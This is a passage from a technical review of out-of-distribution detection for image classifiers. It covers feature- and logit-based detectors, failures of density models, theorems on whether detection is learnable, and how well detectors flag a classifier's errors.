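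Preserving distances can also make a classifier sensitive to differences it should ignore. The inequality above concerns distances between pixels, and by that measure a finely patterned photograph shifted by one pixel can be far from the original. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* reports a related problem, in which forcing a digit classifier to encode colour lowered its performance on coloured digits.

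### Noticing what is missing

Simple detectors still catch many unfamiliar images, so some useful signal must reach the last layer. According to the familiarity hypothesis, that signal is mostly the absence of familiar features. The logit for "dog" is high when the network detects muzzles, paws and other features associated with dogs. On this account, an animal classifier gives a bicycle low logits for every class because it detects few animal features, without detecting the wheels or pedals at all.

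The researchers who proposed the hypothesis trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on images from all ten. Images from the known classes activated about ten features above a fixed level on average, compared with only about six for images from the new classes. When the researchers blurred the main object in photographs of known classes, the AUROC for separating those classes from new ones fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, so hiding a familiar object had much the same effect as replacing it with a new one.

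This explains several kinds of error:

- **False alarms:** a dog half hidden behind a fence shows fewer familiar features and may look new.
- **Missed objects:** a familiar object can hide an unfamiliar one beside it, as the oranges did in the picture of the flying fox.
- **Close relatives:** a new class that shares most of its features with a trained one keeps the logits high. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

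The hypothesis also suggests that training on more classes would help, because the network would learn more specific features. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 other classes to the training data raised the AUROC for detecting ten unseen classes from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the detector still used only the logits of the ten original classes. Some of the gain may come from having nine times as many training images.

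The hypothesis has held up less well in one prediction, that the maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance because each logit uses only the features that matter for its class. The maximum logit did win in the original experiments, by 88.3% to 59.7% on the CIFAR-10 split. But in Müller and Hein's later tests, a Mahalanobis detector with scaled features clearly beat the softmax rule on several modern networks. Scaling every feature list to the same length removes much of the signal from low activation, so low activation can't be the only useful signal in those networks.

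### The wrong questions

Based on these observations, Li and colleagues object that feature-based and logit-based detectors don't measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether the image has unusual features, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Li and colleagues argue that this mismatch causes errors that a better formula can't remove.

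Their clearest example is a ResNet-18 trained on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It labelled 95% of the test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. To separate cats from airplanes and trucks, a network only needs to recognise an animal. The test is deliberately extreme, and a network trained on ImageNet's 120 dog breeds has to learn much finer distinctions.

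To see whether the problem persists in networks trained on ImageNet-1K, Li and colleagues took four such networks and built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on features of both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) images, each labeled as ID or OOD. Real detectors don't have these labels. Even so, the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from the hardest OOD sets, such as ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score "irreducible" error.

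Real detectors also fall short of the oracle, often because they include features that don't help separate ID from OOD images. Suppose a network has 100 unrelated features, each with a variance of 1, and OOD images differ from ID images only by a shift of 3 units in one of them. A detector that checks only that feature has an AUROC of 98%. One that measures the total distance from the ID average also picks up random variation in the other 99 features, which lowers its AUROC to about 67%. With ten features in total, the distance-based detector's AUROC would be about 85%.

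Li and colleagues measured this effect by using OOD images to help the Mahalanobis detector. They found the main directions in which the features vary across ID and OOD images together, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the best result. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, the gain closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

However, the chosen directions did not transfer to other kinds of unfamiliar images. On one transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Choosing useful directions would therefore require knowing in advance which kinds of unfamiliar images the classifier will receive. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to find suitable directions from ID images alone, but on the transformers they were hardly better than the plain Mahalanobis detector,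 and sometimes worse.

Logit-based detectors have a different problem, because a classifier can have low confidence on an ordinary image. If a photograph shows a desk and a laptop, the network may reasonably give each label a probability of 50%, and the softmax rule scores the photograph as more likely to be out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues selected the ImageNet images for which human annotators had accepted several labels. Logit-based detectors separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

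Networks also make the opposite error of being confident about unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the softmax rule had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so it accepted about two thirds of the OOD images as in-distribution. Other logit-based rules also averaged more than 60%.

Two of the paper's other examples are weaker evidence than they seem. All the logit-based detectors performed at about chance level on the "striped" images in Textures, but many of those images show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and a model that handles it well should accept those examples. The second text dataset, QNLI, poses a different task, yet the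 model still accepted 83% to 88% of its examples.

### Ensembles, an "other" class, scale and outliers

Li and colleagues also tested the usual proposed fixes for these problems. Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

A more ambitious suggestion is to use several networks and check whether they disagree. Suppose two networks look at an image that could be a dog or a cat. If both answer 50% dog and 50% cat, they agree that the image is ambiguous. If one answers 90% dog and the other 90% cat, the average is again 50% each, but now the doubt comes from not knowing which network to trust. Researchers call this second kind of doubt epistemic uncertainty, and Bayesian methods estimate it by considering many possible settings of a network's parameters. In symbols,

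total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between them

Measured by entropy, the total is 0.69 in both cases. Disagreement contributes nothing in the first case and 0.37 in the second.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as ID data accumulate. With unlimited data, only one setting of the parameters would remain plausible, so epistemic uncertainty would vanish even though unfamiliar images would still exist. They showed this by fitting a Bayesian classification layer for airplanes, dogs and trucks to the features of an existing ResNet-18. Detection worsened with more training data until it was about as poor as with a single ordinary classifier.

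That experiment varied only the last layer, which has few enough parameters for the data to determine them. In a whole network, many different parameter settings can fit the ID data equally well but behave differently on other inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their copies of ResNet-50. More ID data doesn't necessarily remove this disagreement. But ensembles can't help when every copy ignores the same features, as might happen with the dogs and trucks.

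Another obvious idea is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, since they are closer to porcupines. The training data included only two kinds of outlier, so the experiment shows more about how the method fails than about how often it would fail with a broad collection.

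Larger networks and more data helped, but slowly. Even with the largest of 12 networks, a version of DINOv2 trained on a huge collection of web images, the oracle had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle on every network.

Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class test sets but not on MNIST's digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. It also made the classifier less robust. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, then tested them on corrupted images and on pictures of the same classes from other collections. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these covariate-shifted images by more than ten points, compared with the half point Zhang and colleagues measured on ordinary test images.

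The choice of outliers may explain part of that loss. The outliers contained photographs from ImageNet, as do two of the shifted test sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10. The network may have learned to give low confidence to any image that looks like those photographs. Even so, the result should concern anyone who wants a system to reject new objects and still recognise familiar ones in poor conditions.

### How much of the error is irreducible?

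The oracle's results don't justify the word "irreducible", because the oracle is linear and can only weigh the features and apply one threshold. Suppose one feature is near −3 for dogs, near 3 for cats and near 0 for everything unfamiliar. No single threshold on that feature separates the unfamiliar images from both classes, but distance from zero separates them perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance is also nonlinear, so in principle it could beat the oracle. It didn't in these experiments, which suggests that the oracle is a reasonable guide to what current detectors can achieve, though it isn't a proven limit.

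The oracle also uses only the last layer before classification. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that earlier layers contain useful signals too, and improved detection by training those layers for this purpose and combining their responses. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that without such training, replacing the last layer with a single earlier one gave small and inconsistent gains at best, though combining several layers steadily lowered the false positive rate of CLIP models.

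Research on accuracy under shift provides similar evidence. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained new classifiers on different layers of existing networks. Across six datasets, the best earlier layer generally did better than the last. This shows that the last layer can lose information that would be useful on shifted data, although the experiments didn't measure detection.

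Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of Li and colleagues. Balachandran calls his findings complementary to theirs. He switched off parts of a network, recorded how its output changed, and summarised each input's response in 77 numbers. He compared a linear classifier trained with labelled OOD examples with detectors that used only ID data. The linear classifier had an AUROC of 87% to 100% across 19 tests without data leaks.

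| Test | Best detector without OOD labels | Supervised linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images against house numbers | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Scanned documents against memos | 93.7% | 98.5% |
| Scanned documents against résumés | 88.8% | 99.2% |
| Newsgroup posts against posts about Mac hardware | 59.5% | 88.2% |

The gap was close to zero for the easy images and 2 to 10 points for most of the harder tests. It was very large only for the posts about Mac hardware. Balachandran had reported that the gap grows as the OOD data become more similar to the ID data, but he withdrew that claim after finding that his measure of similarity was itself a detection score.

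He also gives a mathematical reason for the gap. If OOD data have the same spread as ID data but a different average, the AUROC of a simple Mahalanobis detector depends only on the size of the difference, adjusted for the normal variation of each feature, and not on its direction. A supervised classifier can learn the direction from examples, but a detector fitted only to ID data cannot.

This supports the main point of Li and colleagues, that detectors without OOD examples miss information present in the network. Those detectors can still be useful. AdaSCALE's AUROC of 97% on far-OOD images shows that unusual features and uncertain labels often accompany new classes. These measures are indirect, and they work best when the new images are very different from the training data.

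Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. When they compared 54 networks, detection usually improved with ImageNet accuracy, at least up to about 75%. Among the most accurate networks, the training data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others with almost the same accuracy, but they had already trained on the classes that ImageNet-OOD treats as new.

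## Can models of the data itself, or any method, solve detection in general?

A classifier learns only what separates its classes, so some detectors instead model the training images themselves and flag any image the model rates as improbable. These models often rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. Even a perfect model of the training data would not be enough to decide which images to flag, because that also depends on what the unfamiliar images are like. Theorists have since proved that no method can learn from ID data alone to detect every kind of OOD data, though detection is learnable under extra assumptions.

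### Flagging improbable images

A generative model estimates p(x), the probability density of an image x, meaning probability per unit of volume. Generative classifiers choose a label by comparing such densities between classes. A density-based detector instead flags an image when p(x) is low, an idea that goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

One type of generative model, called a flow, turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers f(x) by a reversible calculation. Training adjusts f so that the lists look like random draws from a standard bell curve. The density of an image is then

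log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where p_z is the bell curve's density and the last term measures how much f stretches the space around x.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on several datasets. They measured density in bits per dimension (−log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values), so a lower figure means a higher density.

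| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigns a typical house-number image about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 test image, although it never trained on house numbers.

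Two other kinds of generative model made the same error, and so did Glow models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet. The effect only goes one way, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Averaging five separately trained models barely changed the result. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

### Why house numbers score so highly

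Images with little variation tend to get high densities. Images of a single colour had the highest of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this through variance. If a model is a bell curve with variance σ², test data with the same mean and variance s² have an average log density of

constant − s²/(2σ²)

so data that vary less score higher, whatever σ is. For a simplified Glow, the researchers derived a similar formula for images. House numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less in all three colours, so the formula predicts the reversal for any setting of the model's parameters. Making images greyer also raised their density, as it should on this account. The derivation is approximate and doesn't cover the full Glow model.

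In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues blamed the design of flows. As Li and colleagues describe it, flows tend to learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other and learn little about what the picture shows. This is plausible because the model needs about 10,600 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 test image, and the image's class, one of ten, accounts for at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, of them. A model can therefore get an excellent density score while capturing almost no information about objects. This fits well with the variance explanation, because pixels in smooth images are easy to predict from their neighbours.

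A third explanation is that a region can have high density and still contain almost none of the data. If 3,072 independent numbers are each drawn from a standard bell curve, the density is highest at the point where every number is zero, and it is e^1,536 times lower at a distance of √3,072, or 55.4, from that point. Nearly all random draws still lie at a distance between 53 and 58, because the amount of space at distance r grows in proportion to r^3,071, which more than makes up for the falling density until r reaches about 55. Statisticians call the region that contains nearly all the draws the typical set. On this view, house numbers are like the point at zero, with a density too high to be typical.

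Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath rejected this explanation in 2021. They found it implausible that the OOD images people care about lie where the training data's true density is high, and argued that tiny errors in the estimated density are enough to cause the failure, according to *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a model gives 0.1% of its total probability to house numbers and the rest to CIFAR-10 images. This adds only 0.0014 bits to the 10,600 used to describe each CIFAR-10 image, so training would hardly correct it. A Glow model trained on house numbers describes each of them in about 6,320 bits, and reducing their share of the probability to 0.1% adds only 10 bits. House numbers would still have a far higher density than CIFAR-10 images, even though the model is almost perfect by the usual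 measure.

### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

A typicality test flags an image if its density is unusually high or unusually low, that is, if

|log p(x) + H| > ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training distribution. This should catch many house numbers, whose densities are far above those of CIFAR-10. It should work less well when the densities are similar. Under a Glow trained on ImageNet, for example, CIFAR-10 images had only modestly higher densities than ImageNet's own. Averaging over a group of images makes a small difference easier to notice, but it doesn't reveal which images in the group are unfamiliar.

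Li and colleagues add that whether a point is "typical" depends on what one measures. In the bell-curve example, a point whose 3,072 numbers all equal 1 lies at a distance of 55.4 from the center, so it passes the test. But it is extremely unusual when judged by the average of its numbers, which is 1, because nearly every random draw has an average within 0.06 of zero.

In 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed a likelihood ratio that divides p(x) by the density from a second model, trained on deliberately corrupted data. The second model learns mainly background properties such as smoothness. A smooth image gets a high density from both models, so the division largely cancels the effect of smoothness. This improved detection in their experiments, but it relies on corruption that destroys the content that matters and spares the background.

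Two other remedies reduced the problem with house numbers. Choi and Jang trained several generative models and penalised images on which the models disagreed. Hendrycks and colleagues showed the model outliers during training, as in outlier exposure for classifiers.

### Density depends on the units

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that these failures would persist even if the model matched the training distribution exactly, because density depends on how the data is represented.

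Suppose a factory cuts square tiles whose sides are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. The density of the side length x is 1 everywhere in that range, so no tile looks unusual. If the factory records the area z = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√z), which is 5 for a tile with a side of 0.1 metres and 0.56 for one with a side of 0.9 metres. A detector that flags low densities would now flag the large tiles, although the tiles are the same and both densities are correct.

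The general rule, for any reversible change of description f, is

density of f(x) = density of x / |det ∂f/∂x|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Under mild conditions, some choice of f makes the data uniform, so that every point has a density of 1. A low-density rule then can't rank the points, and a typicality test accepts them all. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to choose f so that the densities follow any ranking, including the reverse of the original.

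One could object that nobody would store photographs in such a contrived form. Pixels are a sensible choice, and network features may be a better one. Le Lan and Dinh would accept that the choice of representation can help, but they argue that it acts as a hidden assumption about which images are unusual, and they want researchers to state it openly.

### What a detector would need to know

A detector should estimate the chance that an image is OOD. By Bayes' rule, that chance rises with the ratio

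p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID)

Changing from side lengths to areas divides the densities of unfamiliar and familiar images by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. A density model supplies only the denominator, the density of familiar images. Flagging images with low density amounts to assuming that the numerator is constant, meaning that unfamiliar images are spread evenly across whatever coordinates the engineer uses.

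Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between modelling data well and detecting OOD data well with two bell curves of variance 1, centred on 0 for ID data and on 2 for OOD data. The correct density model of the ID data is centred on 0. It gives higher density to points nearer 0 and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A model centred on −10 fits the ID data very badly, but it gives higher density to lower numbers and has an AUROC of 92.1%, about the best possible.

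I think this example is less damaging to density models than it looks. The bad model scores higher only because its error happens to point away from the OOD data. If the OOD data were centred on −2 instead, the bad model's AUROC would be 7.9%, while the correct model would still score 85.5%. The correct density is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know where the OOD data will be, even though it isn't the best choice for any particular kind of OOD data.

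The same conflict appears with real images. Li and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each class's features in a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis detector does, then gradually replaced the measured covariances with a crude standard one. The model described ImageNet's features increasingly poorly, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also trained flows of different sizes on celebrity faces and tested them with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The worst flows were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, the better a flow modelled faces, the worse it detected CIFAR-10 images.

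A density can also be too detailed. Suppose a collection is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, all equally common within their species. Each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds assigns every dog a much lower probability than any cat. Modeling only "dog" and "cat" would work better for detecting other animals, but choosing that level of detail again requires knowing what should count as unfamiliar.

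### Detectors based on diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images and now generate much better images than flows. Li and colleagues tested one trained on ImageNet, scoring each image by the model's training loss, which approximates a bound on the image's log density. This score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model could often accurately denoise Textures images, although it had never trained on that dataset.

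This result covers only one way of using a diffusion model. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces DISC, a detector that compares images during denoising at many noise levels, using several similarity measures. It keeps the results as a list instead of reducing them to one score. In an example with a model trained on butterflies, a measure of structure picked out flipped and partly blacked-out pictures, while a measure of perceived similarity responded more to CIFAR images.

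Jaziri and colleagues report that DISC matches or beats leading detectors on image and tabular data, and can also identify which kind of shift has occurred. Existing detectors separated CIFAR-10 from various OOD sets well, but their scores were much less useful for distinguishing those sets from each other. The kind of shift matters in practice because an engineer might clean up a noisy image but collect new training data for an unfamiliar class.

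They also prove that any single score has blind spots. If different images can share a score, shifting probability between them changes the training distribution without changing how often each score occurs. The detector then flags images from the new distribution at exactly the same rate as ID images. The same construction works against a list of scores if different images can share the whole list, so DISC should narrow the blind spots without removing them. The proof doesn't show that such distributions occur in practice.

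### What it means for detection to be learnable

Some undiscovered method might still avoid all these problems. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined this possibility in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

In their framework, a domain consists of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and the share π of test inputs that are OOD. An algorithm A receives a set S of n labelled ID examples, but no OOD data and no information about π. It then picks a rule from a fixed set H, such as all the rules that a certain network can represent. The risk R_D(h) is the average cost of rule h's mistakes in domain D. Detection is learnable for a set of domains if some algorithm satisfies

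average over S of [R_D(A(S)) − the lowest R_D(h) in H] ≤ ε(n)

for every domain in the set, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The algorithm doesn't have to be perfect. It has to approach the best available rule, at a guaranteed pace, whichever domain it faces.

This is possible for ordinary classification with no assumptions about the data, as long as H is not too flexible, but it is impossible for OOD detection if every domain is allowed and H is nontrivial.

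No method can solve detection in general, partly because ID and OOD data can overlap. Suppose ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs are uniform between 1 and 3. An input between 1 and 2 could be either. If 90% of test inputs are OOD, rejecting everything in this overlap gives an error rate of 5%, and accepting it gives 45%. If only 10% are OOD, the two error rates swap. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which rule is better.

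This example depends on π being unknown, but Fang and colleagues extended the theory in 2024 to AUROC, which does not depend on π. Suppose one possible OOD source produces only image A, another produces only image B, and both images can also occur among the ID data. The best ranking puts A last for the first source and B last for the second. No ranking can do both, and a detector can't learn from ID data which source it will face.

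Detection can't be solved in general even if ID and OOD data are guaranteed never to overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and without further assumptions the inputs in each gap could be ID or OOD. Fang and colleagues prove that, under this guarantee, rules based on standard fully connected networks, including softmax and energy scores, can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size. A method that assumes nothing beyond the guarantee could safely accept only the images in its training set.

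### Assumptions that make detection possible

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under some conditions. If only a limited number of ID distributions can occur, detection is learnable exactly when each has a single rule that is nearly optimal for its ID data and for every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Detection is also learnable if all inputs lie in a bounded region and ID and OOD data are always at least a fixed distance apart. The nearest-neighbour detector then succeeds with enough data. They connect this case to far-OOD benchmarks and leave near-OOD detection as an open question.

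Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the amount of training data depend on the distribution. The algorithm must still eventually succeed, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need. The table gives their results for in-distribution and OOD data that never overlap.

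| Further assumption | Learnable eventually? | Learnable with a data limit known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum gap between ID and OOD data | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| ID or OOD density changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| ID region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| ID region is convex and ID data have a density | Yes | No |

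Their basic method accepts an input only if it could not be OOD in any domain that fits the training data. If there is a minimum gap between ID and OOD inputs, it accepts everything within that distance of a training example. If the ID region is convex, it accepts everything inside the convex hull of the training examples.

These methods can need an impossible amount of data. New images almost never fall inside this hull, so the second rule would reject nearly everything. Even if ID data fill only a ten-dimensional cube whose sides are ten times the minimum gap, the first rule needs billions of training examples to accept most of them. Real images probably occupy a much smaller part of the space, which would reduce the number of examples needed, but nobody has measured the gap for the unfamiliar images that a system will encounter.

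The theorems therefore rule out a universal detector, meaning one algorithm guaranteed to work on any OOD data. They don't rule out a detector that works well on the inputs a particular system receives, and they are consistent with high scores on far-OOD benchmarks. They also don't measure how often current detectors fail. The positive results don't guarantee that existing detectors work, because they show only that a suitable algorithm exists, and engineers may train classifiers differently.

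An engineer therefore has to assume something about the unfamiliar inputs. A factory that inspects bottles can list the foreign objects likely to turn up, photograph them and choose a detector that catches them. The makers of a self-driving car can't list everything that might appear on a road, so a good score on the objects they tested doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch others.

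## Can a detector warn when a classifier is about to be wrong?

A detector can give some warning, but the best simple warning is usually the classifier's own confidence. On images with a covariate shift, detectors built to find new classes are mostly worse at identifying the classifier's mistakes than the softmax rule from 2016. A detector from 2026 improves on that rule almost everywhere, but only slightly. Confidence also becomes less reliable as the shift grows, so it is hard to tell from unlabelled data how much accuracy a classifier has lost.

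### What should a detector do with a blurred dog?

The standard detection test mixes ordinary images of trained classes with images of new classes. Full-spectrum detection adds covariate-shifted images of the trained classes, which the detector must also accept. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and the newer photographs in ImageNetV2, and left the new-class images unchanged.

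With a ResNet-50, this lowered the AUROC of MSP, the softmax rule, from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD images and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD images. Most detectors lost more than ten points on near-OOD images. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups during training, lost the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%, which put it above MSP. Varying the training images with AugMix also helped. It raised the near-OOD score of SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class, from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best in the benchmark.

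MSP does much worse on the shifted images than its average score suggests. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, so the enlarged test has about 50,000 shifted images and 45,000 ordinary ones. If MSP still scores 76.02% on the ordinary images, it must score about 47% on the shifted ones to average 60.79%. It therefore rates a shifted image of a trained class as slightly less familiar, on the whole, than an image of a new class.

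Zhang and colleagues regard this as a serious fault. A person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and a system that withholds its answer on every flagged image discards correct answers.

But many of those answers are wrong. The ResNet-50 labelled 76.18% of the ordinary images correctly but only 54.35% of the enlarged set, which implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept every image in the enlarged set, and the classifier would mislabel 46% of them. Rejecting a blurred photo of a dog is useful only if the classifier would have mislabelled it.

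What a detector should flag depends on how the flagged inputs will be used. Researchers who flag wildlife survey photos to discover species missing from the classifier's list don't want thousands of blurred photos of deer. Hospital staff who send flagged scans to a radiologist mainly want to catch the classifier's wrong diagnoses, whatever caused them.

### Measuring the errors that get through

The hospital's task is failure detection, in which the detector should reject the inputs the classifier gets wrong and accept the rest. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-assisted landing, treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for this task.

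Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, of which 20 are wrong. Its operators reject the 20 predictions with the lowest confidence, and 12 of those are wrong. Of the remaining 80, 8 are wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Rejecting 20 predictions at random would remove about 4 errors and leave accuracy at 80%. A perfect ranking would remove all 20 errors.

The share of predictions that the system keeps is its coverage, and the error rate among them is its risk. In this example, coverage is 80% and risk is 10%. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every possible threshold. The area under it, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For a classifier with a 20% error rate, a random ranking gives an AURC of about 20%. Even a perfect ranking gives

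0.2 + 0.8 × ln(0.8) = 0.021, or 2.1%

because the errors come back once coverage exceeds 80%.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends AURC because it takes the classifier's accuracy into account. AUROC can also measure how well a score separates correct answers from errors, but it doesn't account for how many errors there are. Some detectors change how the classifier is trained, and if the change adds easily detected errors, AUROC may rise while the system gets worse.

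Their comparison of two methods on CIFAR-100 shows the difference. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC for errors, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the lower AURC, 6.7% against 7.3%.

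### Do OOD detectors find the errors?

Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors from several research fields on six image datasets. The tests used corrupted images, images from new hospitals and cameras, and images of new classes. For the tests with new classes, they left out ordinary images that the classifier had mislabelled, to focus the score on the new classes. The table shows AURC for a vision transformer.

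| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 7.1% | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 6.3% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| SVHN, with some digits held out as new classes | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

The Mahalanobis detector did best on the new classes and worst on the covariate shifts. Across the whole study, softmax confidence, with or without dropout, was the best or nearly the best score on everything except new classes. Yang and colleagues also found MSP ahead in all five of their failure-detection comparisons. Adding dropout was risky, though, and worsened the transformer's AURC from 6.3% to 30.4% at Camelyon17's new hospital.

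Earlier comparisons may have underrated MSP because of a rounding problem. When a network is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic can round its top probability to exactly 1, which leaves many predictions tied. Using 64-bit numbers fixes this. Jaeger and colleagues found that the rounding lowered the transformer's AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 85.9%.

Guérin and colleagues agree that OOD tests are a poor guide to failure detection, but their results are less favourable to plain confidence. They compared six detectors in 54 combinations of network and test set, covering new classes, covariate shifts and deliberate attacks. The detectors ranked differently at finding OOD images than at finding errors. ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values, helped both MSP and energy, most clearly at finding errors. The study used the best threshold for each test, which requires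 labels a deployed system would not have.

They also tried leaving misclassified training images out of the data that define "familiar". One of the detectors draws a box around the features of each class's training images and rejects anything outside it. A few misclassified images can stretch the box a long way. Leaving them out raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were correct stayed at about 68%.

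### Adding what confidence leaves out

Confidence is a single number, so two images can have the same confidence and very different features. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for information in the features that helps to find errors but is missing from the confidence. Most feature-based scores largely measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the maximum softmax probability (MSP) already reflects, so combining such a score with MSP adds little.

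Their detector, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most and keeps the remainder. It then measures how far the remainder of a new image is from those of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, using the 100th nearest. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, by comparing them with correctly classified validation images. A high percentile means that the image looks typical of correct predictions. The final ranking is equivalent to

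score = s_m^w × s_r^(1 − w)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on ordinary validation images. Suppose an image has average confidence for a correct prediction (s_m = 0.5) but an unusually large distance (s_r = 0.1). With w = 0.95, the score is 0.46, so the distance hardly matters. With w = 0.70, it is 0.31. The chosen weights ranged from 0.95 for networks whose confidence was already a good guide to 0.70 for the one whose confidence was worst.

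Shin and Kim tested 20 detectors on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The table gives the average AUROC for separating correct answers from errors.

| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Maximum logit | 80.2% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| Energy | 77.4% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| ViM | 70.7% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| ASH | 65.7% | 75.9% | 57.8% |
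| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled features | 65.6% | 81.2% | 78.3% |
| CANARY | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

In Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison, the relative Mahalanobis detector with scaled features was the best at finding near-OOD classes on another ViT-B/16. Here it trails MSP by almost 20 points. A detector can be good at identifying unusual images and still be poor at predicting whether the classifier will label them correctly.

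CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, as measured by AURC minus the best value possible at the classifier's accuracy. It lost the other three by tiny margins, but its gains were often tiny too. On ViT-B/16, average AUROC rose from 85.37% to 85.45%. One of the larger gains was on ImageNet-R with a Swin-B transformer, from 82.0% to 83.9%. The 385 combinations are far from independent, because 375 of them use corrupted versions of the same photographs.

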